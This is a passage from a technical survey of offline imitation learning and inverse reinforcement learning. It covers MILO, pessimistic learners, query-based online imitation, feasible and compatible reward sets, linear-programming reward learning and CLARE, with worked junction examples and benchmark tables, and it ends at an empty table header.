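When there are plenty of other transitions, only the part of MILO's bound that depends on the expert data matters, and it grows linearly with $H$. Chang and colleagues contrasted this with a quadratic bound for behaviour cloning. A later analysis by Foster and colleagues weakens the contrast, since cloning a deterministic expert can also give linear growth. MILO's bound is also loose when expert data are scarce. With 100 junctions, 1,000 candidate costs, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 expert pairs, the second term alone is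 46, compared with a worst possible total of 100.

In experiments, MILO did much better than this. Chang and colleagues used five simulated robots and gave the learner a million transitions from a weaker policy, along with very small random samples of state-action pairs from the expert's trajectories, such as 100 pairs for the humanoid. They replaced $\sigma$ with the largest disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same transitions, which estimates uncertainty but lacks the guarantee. They also added the behaviour cloning loss to the objective.

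The table gives MILO's scores as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over five runs. The second column describes the weaker policy in the original data. For the next dataset, Chang and colleagues used a policy that performed roughly half as well, and for the last they used a random policy.

| Robot | Weaker policy's own score | MILO, original data | MILO, data from a policy about half as good | MILO, random data |
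|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

On the original data, MILO beat behaviour cloning on all five robots, whether cloning used the expert data alone or both datasets. Cloning both datasets fails because the method doesn't distinguish good actions from bad. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse on Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots for which Chang and colleagues show the comparison.

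Behaviour cloning can imitate the experts on these robots from a single complete trajectory, and Chang and colleagues took scattered pairs to make its task harder. This choice favours MILO, whose advantage therefore applies when expert data are extremely scarce. The results also depend heavily on coverage. HalfCheetah's score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 when the data came from a worse policy. Chang and colleagues used the policy's performance as a stand-in for coverage instead of varying coverage itself, so the table cannot show how much coverage each robot needs.

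### Between expert data and mixed data

In MILO, the expert's recordings are labeled, but an archive may mix good and bad drivers without labels. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe such archives by a single number, $C^*$, the concentrability of the optimal policy. It is 1 for purely optimal data and rises as bad driving is mixed in. The recordings include rewards, unlike those in standard imitation learning, so a learner can either copy the most common action or compare the rewards for each action.

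At a single junction, $C^*$ is one divided by the share of drivers who took the better road. When it is below 2, most drivers chose correctly, and a learner can copy the majority. If each driver independently has an 80% chance of choosing the better road, the chance that at least half of 100 drivers chose the worse one is at most about $2\times10^{-10}$. The guarantee for a pessimistic learner, which compares lower confidence bounds, improves only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of recordings. But if most drivers chose wrongly, copying the majority fails however many recordings there are, while the pessimistic learner still improves at the rate $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate in both cases, so the learner has to know that the majority is right to benefit from copying it.

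With several kinds of junction, copying the majority is no longer safe even if most drivers overall chose correctly, because the bad drivers may all have used the same few junctions and outnumbered the good ones there. For any $C^*$ between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case where the majority rule loses at least $C^*-1$ even with unlimited data.

Pessimism, on the other hand, works across the whole range. For problems with one decision and at least two states, the pessimistic learner's expected loss is at most of the order of

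$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

apart from logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The second term comes from states in which the best action never appears in the data. With purely expert data it is the only term left, and the rate is the same as for behaviour cloning. With 10 states and 10,000 recordings, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.001 for pure expert data. It rises to about 0.004 when $C^*$ is 1.01 and about 0.03 when $C^*$ is 2. A small share of bad driving is enough to take away most of the advantage of expert data.

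The learner does not need to know $C^*$ to get this result. When almost all the data show one action, the other actions have few trials and large penalties, so the learner copies the common action without being told to imitate. As the data become more varied, the penalties even out and the learner's choice depends on the rewards.

For problems with many stages, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match in $N$ and $C^*$, but not in the horizon, both when $C^*$ is within about $1/N$ of 1 and when it is clearly above 1. Between these two ranges, their upper bound is higher than the lower bound. They conjecture that pessimism is optimal there too, but the proof is harder because whether the learner picks the right action also depends on its value estimates for later stages.

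### Asking when plausible experts disagree

The guarantees so far assume that each trip starts afresh. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. It compares a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car. Its learner acts in one unbroken sequence and may ask the expert to act at any time. The learner is cautious about what the expert would do and does not need to learn the dynamics.

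The learner starts with a finite or countable set of models of the expert. Each model gives a probability for every action after every possible history. Each also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the expert acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.

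The learner then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability $\theta$ the learner asks the expert to choose the action. Suppose the expert takes the main road 90% of the time under one model and 60% under another, and otherwise takes the shortcut. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for the main road and 0.1 for the shortcut, so $\theta$ is 0.3. If the expert never takes the shortcut under one of the kept models, the learner never takes it without asking the expert.

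This rule limits how much more likely an action can become. If the true model is among those kept, the learner's own probability for an action is at most the expert's probability $p$. Asking adds $\theta p$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)p$. In the example, if the 90% model is correct, the chance of taking the shortcut rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The learner stays close to the expert over a long period if these factors stay close to 1, so it must ask less and less.

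Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among those kept at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also prove a limit on the query probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\leq\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Because the sum is finite, the query probability tends to zero, but the questions may never stop. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of questions in the first $t$ steps is at most $t^{2/3}$ times the cube root of the right-hand side.

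The last main theorem bounds the probability that the learner causes an event that is unlikely when the expert acts, such as a crash. It applies if the environment responds to actions in the same way whoever chooses them. Let $p$ now be the probability of the event under the expert. As $p$ goes to zero, so does the upper bound on the event's probability under the learner, as long as the true model stays among those kept. The bound falls very slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the logarithm of $1/p$. Cohen and colleagues can bound only the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. If the sum of the probabilities themselves never exceeded 1, no event could be more than about 2.7 times as likely under the learner as under the expert.

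Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, each of whom leaves if they notice that the recommendations no longer fit. The learner has 531,441 possible models of the agent and uses $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left. Clients request a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the learner queried the agent on about 4% of those steps. If all the models start with the same weight, the theoretical limit on the number of queries is about $6\times10^{19}$, far more than the number of steps, so the guarantee does not explain the good result. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the expert act alone for a while at the start, which usually gives the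 true model more weight and allows a larger $\alpha$.

Asking also requires an expert who can take over in time. A client can wait for a recommendation, but a driver approaching a junction needs an answer within seconds. A learner with only an archive cannot ask at all. It can still calculate $\theta$ to find the states where plausible models of the expert disagree, but it needs another safe option in those states, such as stopping the car.

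The guarantees also require the set of models to include the true one and $\alpha$ to be well below the true model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate that weight, and they acknowledge that in many settings no model in the set will match the expert. In that case, all the kept models may agree on an action the expert would never take, and the learner will take it without asking the expert.

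## Which rewards can be learned from partial data

A learner can imitate an expert without knowing what the expert wants, but to explain the expert's behavior, it needs the rewards that fit it. Which rewards fit depends partly on where unrecorded actions lead. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues work out how much a learner can still find out about these rewards.

The expert is assumed to always take the same action in a given state at a given stage. The learner has recordings of the expert, which show its choices, and recordings of a behavioural policy, which show where actions lead. The behavioural policy may try other actions, but in every state the expert visits, it must sometimes take the expert's action. The expert's own policy meets this condition, so learning from the expert's recordings alone is a special case. To isolate the effect of missing data, assume that the learner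 knows the exact probability of every recorded transition. With a finite number of recordings, it would also need a confidence set around its estimates of these probabilities.

### Optimal everywhere or optimal from the start

Metelli and colleagues' older definition of the feasible set requires the expert's policy $\pi_E$ to satisfy

$$Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) \geq Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)$$

for every state, action and stage, including states the expert never visits.

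The junction example has had only one decision so far. Suppose the shortcut now leads straight to the office, on time with probability 0.3 and late with probability 0.5, or to a closed level crossing with probability 0.2. At the crossing, a driver who waits is always late, and one who turns back is on time half the time. If the driver makes the better choice and turns back, the shortcut gets the driver to work on time with probability $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, the same $q$ as before.

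Suppose a reward gives 1 for being on time, $x$ for taking the shortcut and 0 for everything else. Turning back is then worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0. If the expert would turn back at the crossing, the reward is feasible under the older definition for any $x$ up to 0.6. If the expert would wait there, no $x$ makes the reward feasible, because waiting is worse than turning back. The expert never reaches the crossing, so its recordings are the same in both cases.

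Lazzati and colleagues require only that no policy earns more than the expert's from the start. Write $V_{p,r}^{\pi}$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$ and reward $r$. The feasible set is then

$$\mathcal{R}_p = \left\{ r : V_{p,r}^{\pi_E} = \max_{\pi} V_{p,r}^{\pi} \right\}.$$

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows which states matter. Let $Q_h^*(s,a)$ be the expected total for taking action $a$ and making the best possible choices afterwards. Then

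$$\max_{\pi} V_{p,r}^{\pi} - V_{p,r}^{\pi_E} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\max_a Q_h^*(s_h,a) - Q_h^*(s_h,\pi_E(s_h))\right].$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when the expert's action has the highest $Q^*$ in every state the expert reaches. $Q^*$ is calculated as if the best action is taken in states the expert never reaches, whatever the expert would do there. At the junction, the main road must be at least as good as taking the shortcut and then turning back, so $x \leq 0.6$ whether or not the expert would wait.

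The newer set is the union of the older sets over every way of filling in the expert's missing choices. It therefore contains the older set, and the two are equal if the expert visits every state at every stage.

### Two cities with the same recordings

Even under the newer definition, the learner needs to know where the rejected actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues call a set learnable if some method can estimate it to within any chosen margin of error, with any chosen probability below 1, from a finite number of recordings. They prove that the newer feasible set is not learnable if some policy can reach a state that never appears in the behavioural data, even if the learner already knows what the expert would do in every state. The older set is not learnable if even one action in one state is missing from the data, whether or not that state is reachable.

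The proof compares two environments in which the expert's recordings have the same distribution but the feasible sets differ. Suppose the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.4 in one city and 0.8 in another, and the expert takes the main road in both. The feasible sets are then $x \leq 0.6$ and $x \leq 0.2$.

The set is not learnable. If it were, some method would, given enough recordings, estimate the limit to within 0.1 of the correct value more than half the time. Its estimate would then fall between 0.5 and 0.7 more than half the time in the first city, and between 0.1 and 0.3 equally often in the second. But the estimates depend only on the recordings, so they have the same distribution in both cities. Both ranges would need a probability above one half under that distribution, which is impossible because they do not overlap.

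Missing data about a state doesn't matter if no policy can reach it, because the state's dynamics and rewards then don't affect whether the expert's policy is optimal from the start.

### The inner and outer sets

Since the feasible set itself is out of reach, Lazzati and colleagues bound it from both sides. Let $[p]$ be the set of all dynamics that agree with the true dynamics $p$ on every state, action and stage that the behavioural policy visits with positive probability. Elsewhere, these dynamics can be anything. The inner and outer sets, which they call the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, are

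$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

A reward is in the inner set $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ if it explains the expert under all dynamics in $[p]$, and in the outer set $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ if it explains the expert under at least one of them. The true dynamics $p$ are in $[p]$, so $\mathcal{R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_p \subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\cup}$. If the data cover everything, $[p]$ contains only $p$ and the three sets are equal.

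With only the expert's recordings, $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The inner set, where $x + q \leq 1$ holds for every such $q$, is therefore $x \leq 0$, and the outer set, where it holds for at least one, is $x \leq 1$.

Recordings of other drivers narrow the gap. Suppose other drivers take the shortcut but all wait at the crossing. The learner knows that the shortcut leads directly to the office on time with probability 0.3 and to the crossing with probability 0.2. It does not know how often turning back works, so the shortcut's chance of success with the best choices is between 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the limits on $x$ for three kinds of data.

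| Recordings | Inner set | Feasible set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | $x \leq 0$ | $x \leq 0.6$ | $x \leq 1$ |
| Also drivers who take the shortcut and always wait at the crossing | $x \leq 0.5$ | $x \leq 0.6$ | $x \leq 0.7$ |
| Also drivers who turn back at the crossing | $x \leq 0.6$ | $x \leq 0.6$ | $x \leq 0.6$ |

The remaining gap in the second row is 0.2, which is the probability of reaching the crossing multiplied by the difference between being on time and being late. An unrecorded action matters less if drivers rarely get a chance to take it or if little depends on it.

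The inner and outer sets are learnable because they depend only on the expert's choices in the states it visits and on the recorded transitions. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that they are the tightest learnable bounds. Suppose a method uses only the expert's recordings and outputs every $x$ up to 0.3 as feasible. This is correct when $q$ is 0.4, but the method would give the same output when $q$ is 0.8, where a reward with $x = 0.3$ makes the shortcut worth 1.1, more than the main road. In general, if a method's supposed subset contains a reward outside the inner set, some dynamics in $[p]$ make that reward infeasible without changing the data. The reverse argument applies to the outer set. For example, a method that excluded every $x$ above 0.9 would wrongly reject 0.95 in a city where $q$ is 0.02.

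The result applies to learners that assume nothing about unrecorded transitions. If the learner assumed that no shortcut in the region succeeds more than 80% of the time, the inner set would grow to $x \leq 0.2$. That assumption has to come from outside the recordings, and if it is wrong, the inner set may contain rewards that do not explain the expert.

### Explaining the behaviour without finding the reward

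Every reward in the inner set explains the expert's behaviour, but the expert's own reward may not be in the set. Suppose the expert values the shortcut at $x = 0.5$. With only the expert's recordings, the inner set stops at 0, so it excludes this value. A learner who picks $x = 0$ or $x = -1$ explains the behaviour correctly, in that a driver with that reward would take the main road. The learner may still be wrong about how much the expert likes the shortcut, or even whether the expert likes it at all.

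The outer set always contains the expert's reward, but it also contains rewards that do not explain the behaviour. For example, with $x = 0.9$, the shortcut's true value is 1.3, so a driver with that reward would leave the main road. A learner can safely use any reward from the inner set to train a policy for the same environment, provided it breaks ties in the expert's favour. It needs the outer set to rule out hypotheses about what the expert wants, because a reward outside that set cannot be the expert's.

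Rewards between the two sets remain undecided, but some are riskier than others. *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no test with the amount by which the expert's total falls below the best possible total under a given reward. When some of the dynamics are unknown, this shortfall has a best case and a worst case. With only the expert's recordings and $x$ between 0 and 1, the best case is zero and the worst case is $x$, which occurs if the shortcut always succeeds. The values $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$ are both undecided, but the shortfall is at most 0.1 under the first and could be as large as 0.9 under the second.

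### What the expert's recordings alone can support

At the junction, no reward in the inner set pays the driver more for taking the shortcut than for taking the main road. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If the data come only from the expert, then for every reward in the inner set, every state the expert visits and every action $a$,

$$r_h(s,a) \leq r_h(s,\pi_E(s)).$$

To see why, suppose the expert never takes some action in a state it visits. The data don't show where this action leads, so under some dynamics in $[p]$ it leads exactly where the expert's action does. A reward in the inner set must make the expert optimal under these dynamics too. Since both actions then have the same future, the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as the other.

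Lazzati and colleagues' own proof uses a worse case, in which the untried action leads straight to the most valuable next state. This gives a stricter limit:

$$r_h(s,a) \leq r_h(s,\pi_E(s)) - \left(\max_{s'} V_{h+1}^*(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_h(\cdot|s,\pi_E(s))}\left[V_{h+1}^*(s')\right]\right).$$

Here $V_{h+1}^*(s')$ is the expected total reward from $s'$ onwards under the best choices. The bracket is never negative, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. If only 90% of trips on the main road were on time, the shortcut might still be perfectly reliable, so the inner set would shrink to $x \leq 0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. A reward that is the same for both roads would then no longer qualify.

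The restriction can also keep one reward and exclude another that is equivalent to it in the true environment. The reward with $x = 0$ is in the inner set. Applying the earlier potential shaping to it makes arriving on time worth 2 and lowers the immediate rewards to $-1$ for the main road and $-0.4$ for the shortcut. The shaped reward is not in the inner set because its immediate reward is higher for the shortcut than for the main road. If the shortcut always succeeded, its total under the shaped reward would be 1.6, and the expert would be wrong to avoid it.

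Lazzati and colleagues call the general result "a bitter lesson" because it brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning. One reason to learn a reward was to work out whether the driver should change route when the council repairs the shortcut. A reward from the inner set cannot be used for this if the learner has only the expert's recordings, because by definition it keeps the main road optimal however reliable the shortcut becomes. But the optimal route can still change if the main road does. Suppose roadworks reduce the chance of arriving on time by the main road to 0.3, and the chance by the shortcut is now 0.7. Under a reward with $x = -0.2$, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and the main road 0.3, so the driver changes route, while a clone keeps taking the main road.

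The restriction disappears if the learner knows the transitions of an action the expert did not take and they differ from those of the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues prove that some reward in the inner set is then higher for the action not taken than for the expert's.

One can construct such a reward for any state before the last stage. Since the transitions differ, some next state $s'$ is more likely after the expert's action than after the other action, by some margin $g$. Let every action in $s'$ have reward 1 at the next stage, and let everything else have reward 0 from then on. The next state then has value 1 if it is $s'$ and 0 otherwise, whatever the unrecorded dynamics are. The expert's action therefore has an expected future reward $g$ higher than the other action's, so the other action's immediate reward can be up to $g$ higher without making it the better choice. Up to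 and including the current stage, the reward is 0 for the expert's actions and for all actions in states the expert never visits. All other rejected actions have reward $-1$, which is low enough to keep the expert optimal there too.

At the junction, $s'$ is the state of arriving on time and $g$ is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The learner can now accept any $x$ up to 0.6, including the expert's 0.5. If the shortcut always succeeded, as the main road does, knowing this would not help, because the two roads would differ only in their immediate rewards and the expert's choice would imply that $x$ is at most 0.

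The benefit is limited to actions whose transitions the learner knows. If there were a second shortcut that nobody had ever taken, no reward in the inner set could give it a higher immediate reward than the main road, however many trips the learner had seen down the first shortcut.

### Almost constant rewards under the older definition

The learner can learn much less under the older definition. It does not know what the expert would do in unvisited states, so the inner set must allow for every possible choice there and every possible set of unrecorded transitions.

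Suppose that at every stage at least one state is missing from the behavioural data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the older definition's inner set then contains only rewards of a nearly constant form. Each stage $h$ after the first has a single number $k_h$. Every action in an unvisited state has reward exactly $k_h$. In a visited state, the expert's action has reward $k_h$ and the others have reward at most $k_h$. The same holds for the first stage, except that each possible starting state can have its own number.

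The proof starts with an unvisited state. The expert might take any action there, so every action must be optimal under any transitions. If two actions lead to the same next state, they must have the same immediate reward. If they lead to different next states, those states must have the same value, since the immediate rewards are equal. The dynamics could send the two actions to any pair of next states, so all states at the next stage have the same value. From the second stage on, the choice of action therefore doesn't affect future value, and the expert's action in a visited state must have the same reward as any action in an unvisited state. The actions the expert rejected can have the same reward or a lower one.

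This restriction can leave the inner set empty. Suppose the example of the junction without the crossing also has a car park on the other side of town, where no trip starts. The car park has two exits, and nobody has recorded where either one leads. Under the older definition, both exits must be optimal even if one always gets the driver to the office on time and the other always makes the driver late. That is possible only if being on time and being late are worth the same, so if being on time is worth 1 and being late is worth 0, no value of $x$ is left in the inner set. More recordings of the shortcut would not help, because the restriction depends on which states appear in the data, not on the transition probabilities. Under the newer definition, the car park has no effect, since no policy can reach it from the junction. The inner set is still $x \leq 0$ with only the expert's recordings,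 and $x \leq 0.6$ once the learner knows $q$.

The newer definition also has a drawback. A reward in its inner set may favour waiting at the level crossing, even though the expert would turn back, as long as the main road remains the best choice at the junction. If a diversion forces the driver onto the shortcut, the guarantee does not cover what to do at the crossing.

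## Conservative reward learning in large state spaces

With a finite number of recordings, a learner can estimate the inner and outer sets from a confidence set based on visit counts. The estimated inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert under every model in the confidence set, and the estimated outer set contains those that explain it under at least one. This works when the data include many visits to the same states. A robot with continuous joint angles and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state, so each count is zero or one. The L1 ball around each recorded transition is then wide enough to contain every distribution, so the confidence set excludes no possible dynamics.

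In offline reinforcement learning, the usual way to handle large state spaces is to assume that the rewards and dynamics are linear in $d$ known features, so that the learner estimates $d$ quantities instead of one for every state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption does not make the feasible reward set learnable in large problems. Their proof can be restated with a city of $S$ junctions. Each trip starts at a random junction, where the expert chooses between the main road and a shortcut. The main road gives a reward of $\theta$ at every junction, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the shortcut gives 0. If the expert takes the main road everywhere, the feasible values of $\theta$ run from 0 to 1. If it takes the shortcut at just one junction, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible, because a positive $\theta$ makes that choice a mistake and a negative one makes all the others mistakes.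 A learner that has seen the expert take the main road at all but one of a million junctions therefore cannot tell which set is correct.

The features simplify the rewards and the dynamics, but they don't restrict how the expert's choices vary from state to state. In the worst case, any method therefore needs at least $S$ samples of those choices, even if it can pick the states.

### Grading rewards by the expert's shortfall

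In the city example with $\theta = 1$, an expert who takes the shortcut at one junction in a million loses only a millionth of a point per trip on average. The feasible set excludes this reward, just as it excludes one under which every choice is wrong. Reward compatibility instead accepts any reward under which the expert falls short of the best possible total by at most some threshold $\Delta$.

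For each reward, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm averages the total reward over the expert's recorded trajectories, estimates the best possible total by planning with separate transition data, and subtracts the first from the second to get the expert's shortfall. Neither estimate requires the expert's action in every state. If the learner can explore the environment and the features are known, estimating the shortfall to within $\epsilon$ for every reward takes a number of expert trajectories that grows as $H^3 d/\epsilon^2$ and a number of exploratory trajectories that grows as $H^5 d^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on the number of states.

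In return, an accepted reward is no longer guaranteed to make the expert optimal. At the junction with $q = 0.4$, the shortfall is $x - 0.6$ for any $x$ above 0.6. Suppose the estimates are accurate to within 0.02 and the learner must accept only rewards with a shortfall of at most 0.05. If it accepts rewards whose estimated shortfall is at most 0.03, it accepts every $x$ up to 0.61 and none above 0.65. Some of the accepted rewards may make the main road slightly suboptimal. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 does not solve this. To exclude every infeasible reward, the learner would have to require an estimate below $-0.02$, and it might then accept no rewards at all.

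With fixed data, the learner can apply the threshold to the worst-case shortfall, which it computes by working backwards from the last stage and assuming that each unrecorded action leads to the most valuable next state. With only the expert's recordings and a threshold of 0.1, the learner accepts any $x$ up to 0.1, whereas the inner set includes only $x$ up to 0. A positive threshold therefore admits some rewards that are higher for the rejected action than for the expert's, all of which the inner set excludes.

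This offline version, however, does not scale to large state spaces. The number of trajectories it needs is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability with which the behavioural policy visits any state-action pair, and that probability shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows. Lazzati and colleagues leave an offline version for linear features to future work. So far, the approach scales only for learners that can explore, while an offline learner can estimate each reward's worst-case shortfall to within $\epsilon$ in problems small enough to store in a table.

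### A reward set made of linear constraints

Another way to make a reward set manageable is to give it a simple shape. In 2024, Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, described the set by linear inequalities. They use an unlimited horizon with discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution over starting states and $d_E(s,a)$ the discounted share of time that the expert spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expert is optimal under $r$ exactly when some function $v$ satisfies

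$$v(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for all } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) \;\leq\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_E(s,a).$$

The first line requires $v$ to be at least the best achievable value in every state. The second requires the expert's return from the start to be at least the value of $v$ there. When the dynamics are known, both constraints are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so standard software can quickly search the set for a reward with some desired property. At the junction, ignoring discounting, the conditions are $v \geq 1$, $v \geq x + 0.4$ and $v \leq 1$, which again give $x \leq 0.6$.

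When the dynamics and visit frequencies are estimated, these conditions may exclude the true reward, so Kim and colleagues relax them. They multiply each constraint in the first line by how often the expert takes that action, which lets them use recorded frequencies directly. A tolerance $\epsilon_x$ allows for estimated arrivals and departures that do not balance exactly. A second tolerance, $\epsilon_g$, lets the expert fall slightly short of the best total. At the junction, an $\epsilon_g$ of 0.05 raises the limit on $x$ to 0.65.

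Kim and colleagues bound how far the expert can fall short under any reward in the relaxed set. Rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, and totals are multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that they do too. With $N$ recorded trips of $H$ steps, the expert's total is at most

$$\epsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^H + (1-\gamma^H)\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + B\sqrt{\frac{2SA\log(2/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

below that of any comparison policy, with probability at least $1-3\delta$. The comparison policies are those that visit no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the expert.

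Kim and colleagues state that a large enough $B$ covers every policy. But their proof rewrites a policy's visits as multiples of the expert's, which is possible only if the policy stays within the states and actions that the expert visits. For an action the expert never takes, the constraint is multiplied by zero and disappears, and the method sets the action's reward to 0. At the junction, a reward of $-1$ for taking the main road and 0 for everything else satisfies all the remaining constraints, although the shortcut would be better. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, no other policy stays within its recordings, so the guarantee is trivial. The guarantee becomes informative when the expert sometimes takes different actions in the same state.

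The set always contains the zero reward, which is useless for training. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap in total reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This requires a few recordings of the poor policy. At the junction, with $q$ known and $x$ restricted to $[-1, 1]$, the rule gives $x = -1$, the same arbitrary answer as Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule.

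Human judgements are a less arbitrary way to exclude the zero reward. Suppose someone who knows the driver's tastes reports that a punctual trip by the shortcut is better than a punctual trip by the main road by at least 0.2. This adds the linear constraint $x \geq 0.2$, which together with the expert's behaviour confines $x$ to between 0.2 and 0.6 and so excludes the zero reward. However, this approach requires evidence that recordings of the expert don't contain.

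For larger problems, the learner can describe $r$ and $v$ with a small number of parameters. If $r$ and $v$ are linear in these parameters, the problem remains a linear program, and the computation needed depends on the number of parameters instead of on $S$ and $A$. The error bound still grows with $\sqrt{SA}$, so it guarantees nothing for continuous states. With neural networks, the problem would also no longer be a linear program, and Kim and colleagues leave them to later work.

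### Learning one cautious reward

Methods for continuous control usually learn a single reward rather than a set. A common starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which repeatedly raises the reward on the expert's recorded state-action pairs, lowers it on those the current policy visits, and then improves the policy for the new reward. Offline, the policy must be trained inside a dynamics model fitted to the data. A network trained mostly on main-road trips may predict that the shortcut also always arrives on time. A policy that takes the shortcut then collects the high reward for punctuality in a part of the model that no data support. The reward network adds to the problem because it assigns a reward to every state, including unrecorded ones.

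Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this reward extrapolation error. Their method, whose name stands for conservative model-based reward learning, uses a small set of expert data and a second set of possibly worse data. It adjusts the reward to minimise

$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta r] \;+\; Z\psi(r).$$

The first average is over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the model, the second is over the expert data, and the third is over all the recordings. The function $\psi$ keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and $Z$ is 1 plus the average of $\beta$ over the recordings. With $\beta = 0$ everywhere, this is the ordinary method. A positive $\beta(s,a)$ raises the reward on a recorded pair, whoever produced it, and a negative one lowers the reward the pair would otherwise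 get from the expert data.

To choose $\beta$, Yue and colleagues bound the learner's loss under the true reward. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. For rewards between $-1$ and 1 and totals again multiplied by $1-\gamma$,

$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\pi} \;\leq\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\right] + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d_\pi, \tilde d_E) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde d_E, d_E).$$

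The first term is the model's error along the learner's own path. The second is the distance between the learner's visits in the model, $\hat d_\pi$, and the expert's recorded visits, $\tilde d_E$. The third is the sampling error in the expert data.

Imitating the expert in a poorly modelled state lowers the second term but raises the first. Moving a small share $m$ of the visits from such a state to the best-modelled one adds at most $2m$ to the second term and reduces the first by $2\gamma m\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in TV error between the two states. The move is worthwhile when $\Delta$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With long horizons, very small differences in modelling error are therefore enough for the rule to favour departing from the expert's behaviour.

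The ideal weights depend on the true model error, which the learner does not know. Yue and colleagues instead train several networks that each predict a distribution over next states, and use the largest predicted spread as the measure of uncertainty. The user sets a limit $u$ on this uncertainty. The method removes the weight of expert pairs above the limit and shares it equally among all recorded pairs below it. Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 from other drivers, and 1,000 of each are above the limit. The uncertain expert pairs held 20% of the weight, which is now divided equally among the 8,000 pairs below the limit. Half of those are from other drivers, so the other drivers' pairs end up with 10% of the total weight and the expert's with 90%. If all the expert pairs are below the limit, $\beta$ is zero and the other drivers' data only help to train the dynamics model.

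This approach builds its caution into a single learned reward. The bound holds for finite state and action spaces, and the optimal weights also assume a known model error. A network's predicted spread estimates how variable the outcome is, which may differ from how wrong the network is. The bound also covers only the policy's return. Yue and colleagues do not prove that the expert is optimal or nearly optimal under the learned reward, so that reward could lie outside the feasible set.

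### Benchmark results for CLARE

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with 10,000 recorded state-action pairs. In one condition, all the pairs came from an expert. In the second, half came from a medium-quality policy, and in the third, half came from a random policy. They compared CLARE with behaviour cloning and four other methods. IQ-Learn represents the reward and policy with one Q-function, AVRIL learns an approximate probability distribution over rewards, and EDM imitates without learning a reward. MOMAX is maximum-entropy learning that is conservative in the policy step but not in the reward.

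Each score in the table is an average over seven runs, divided by the average score of the expert data. Each cell lists CLARE's score first and the best other method's second.

| Robot | Expert and random data | Expert and medium data | Expert data only |
|---|---|---|---|
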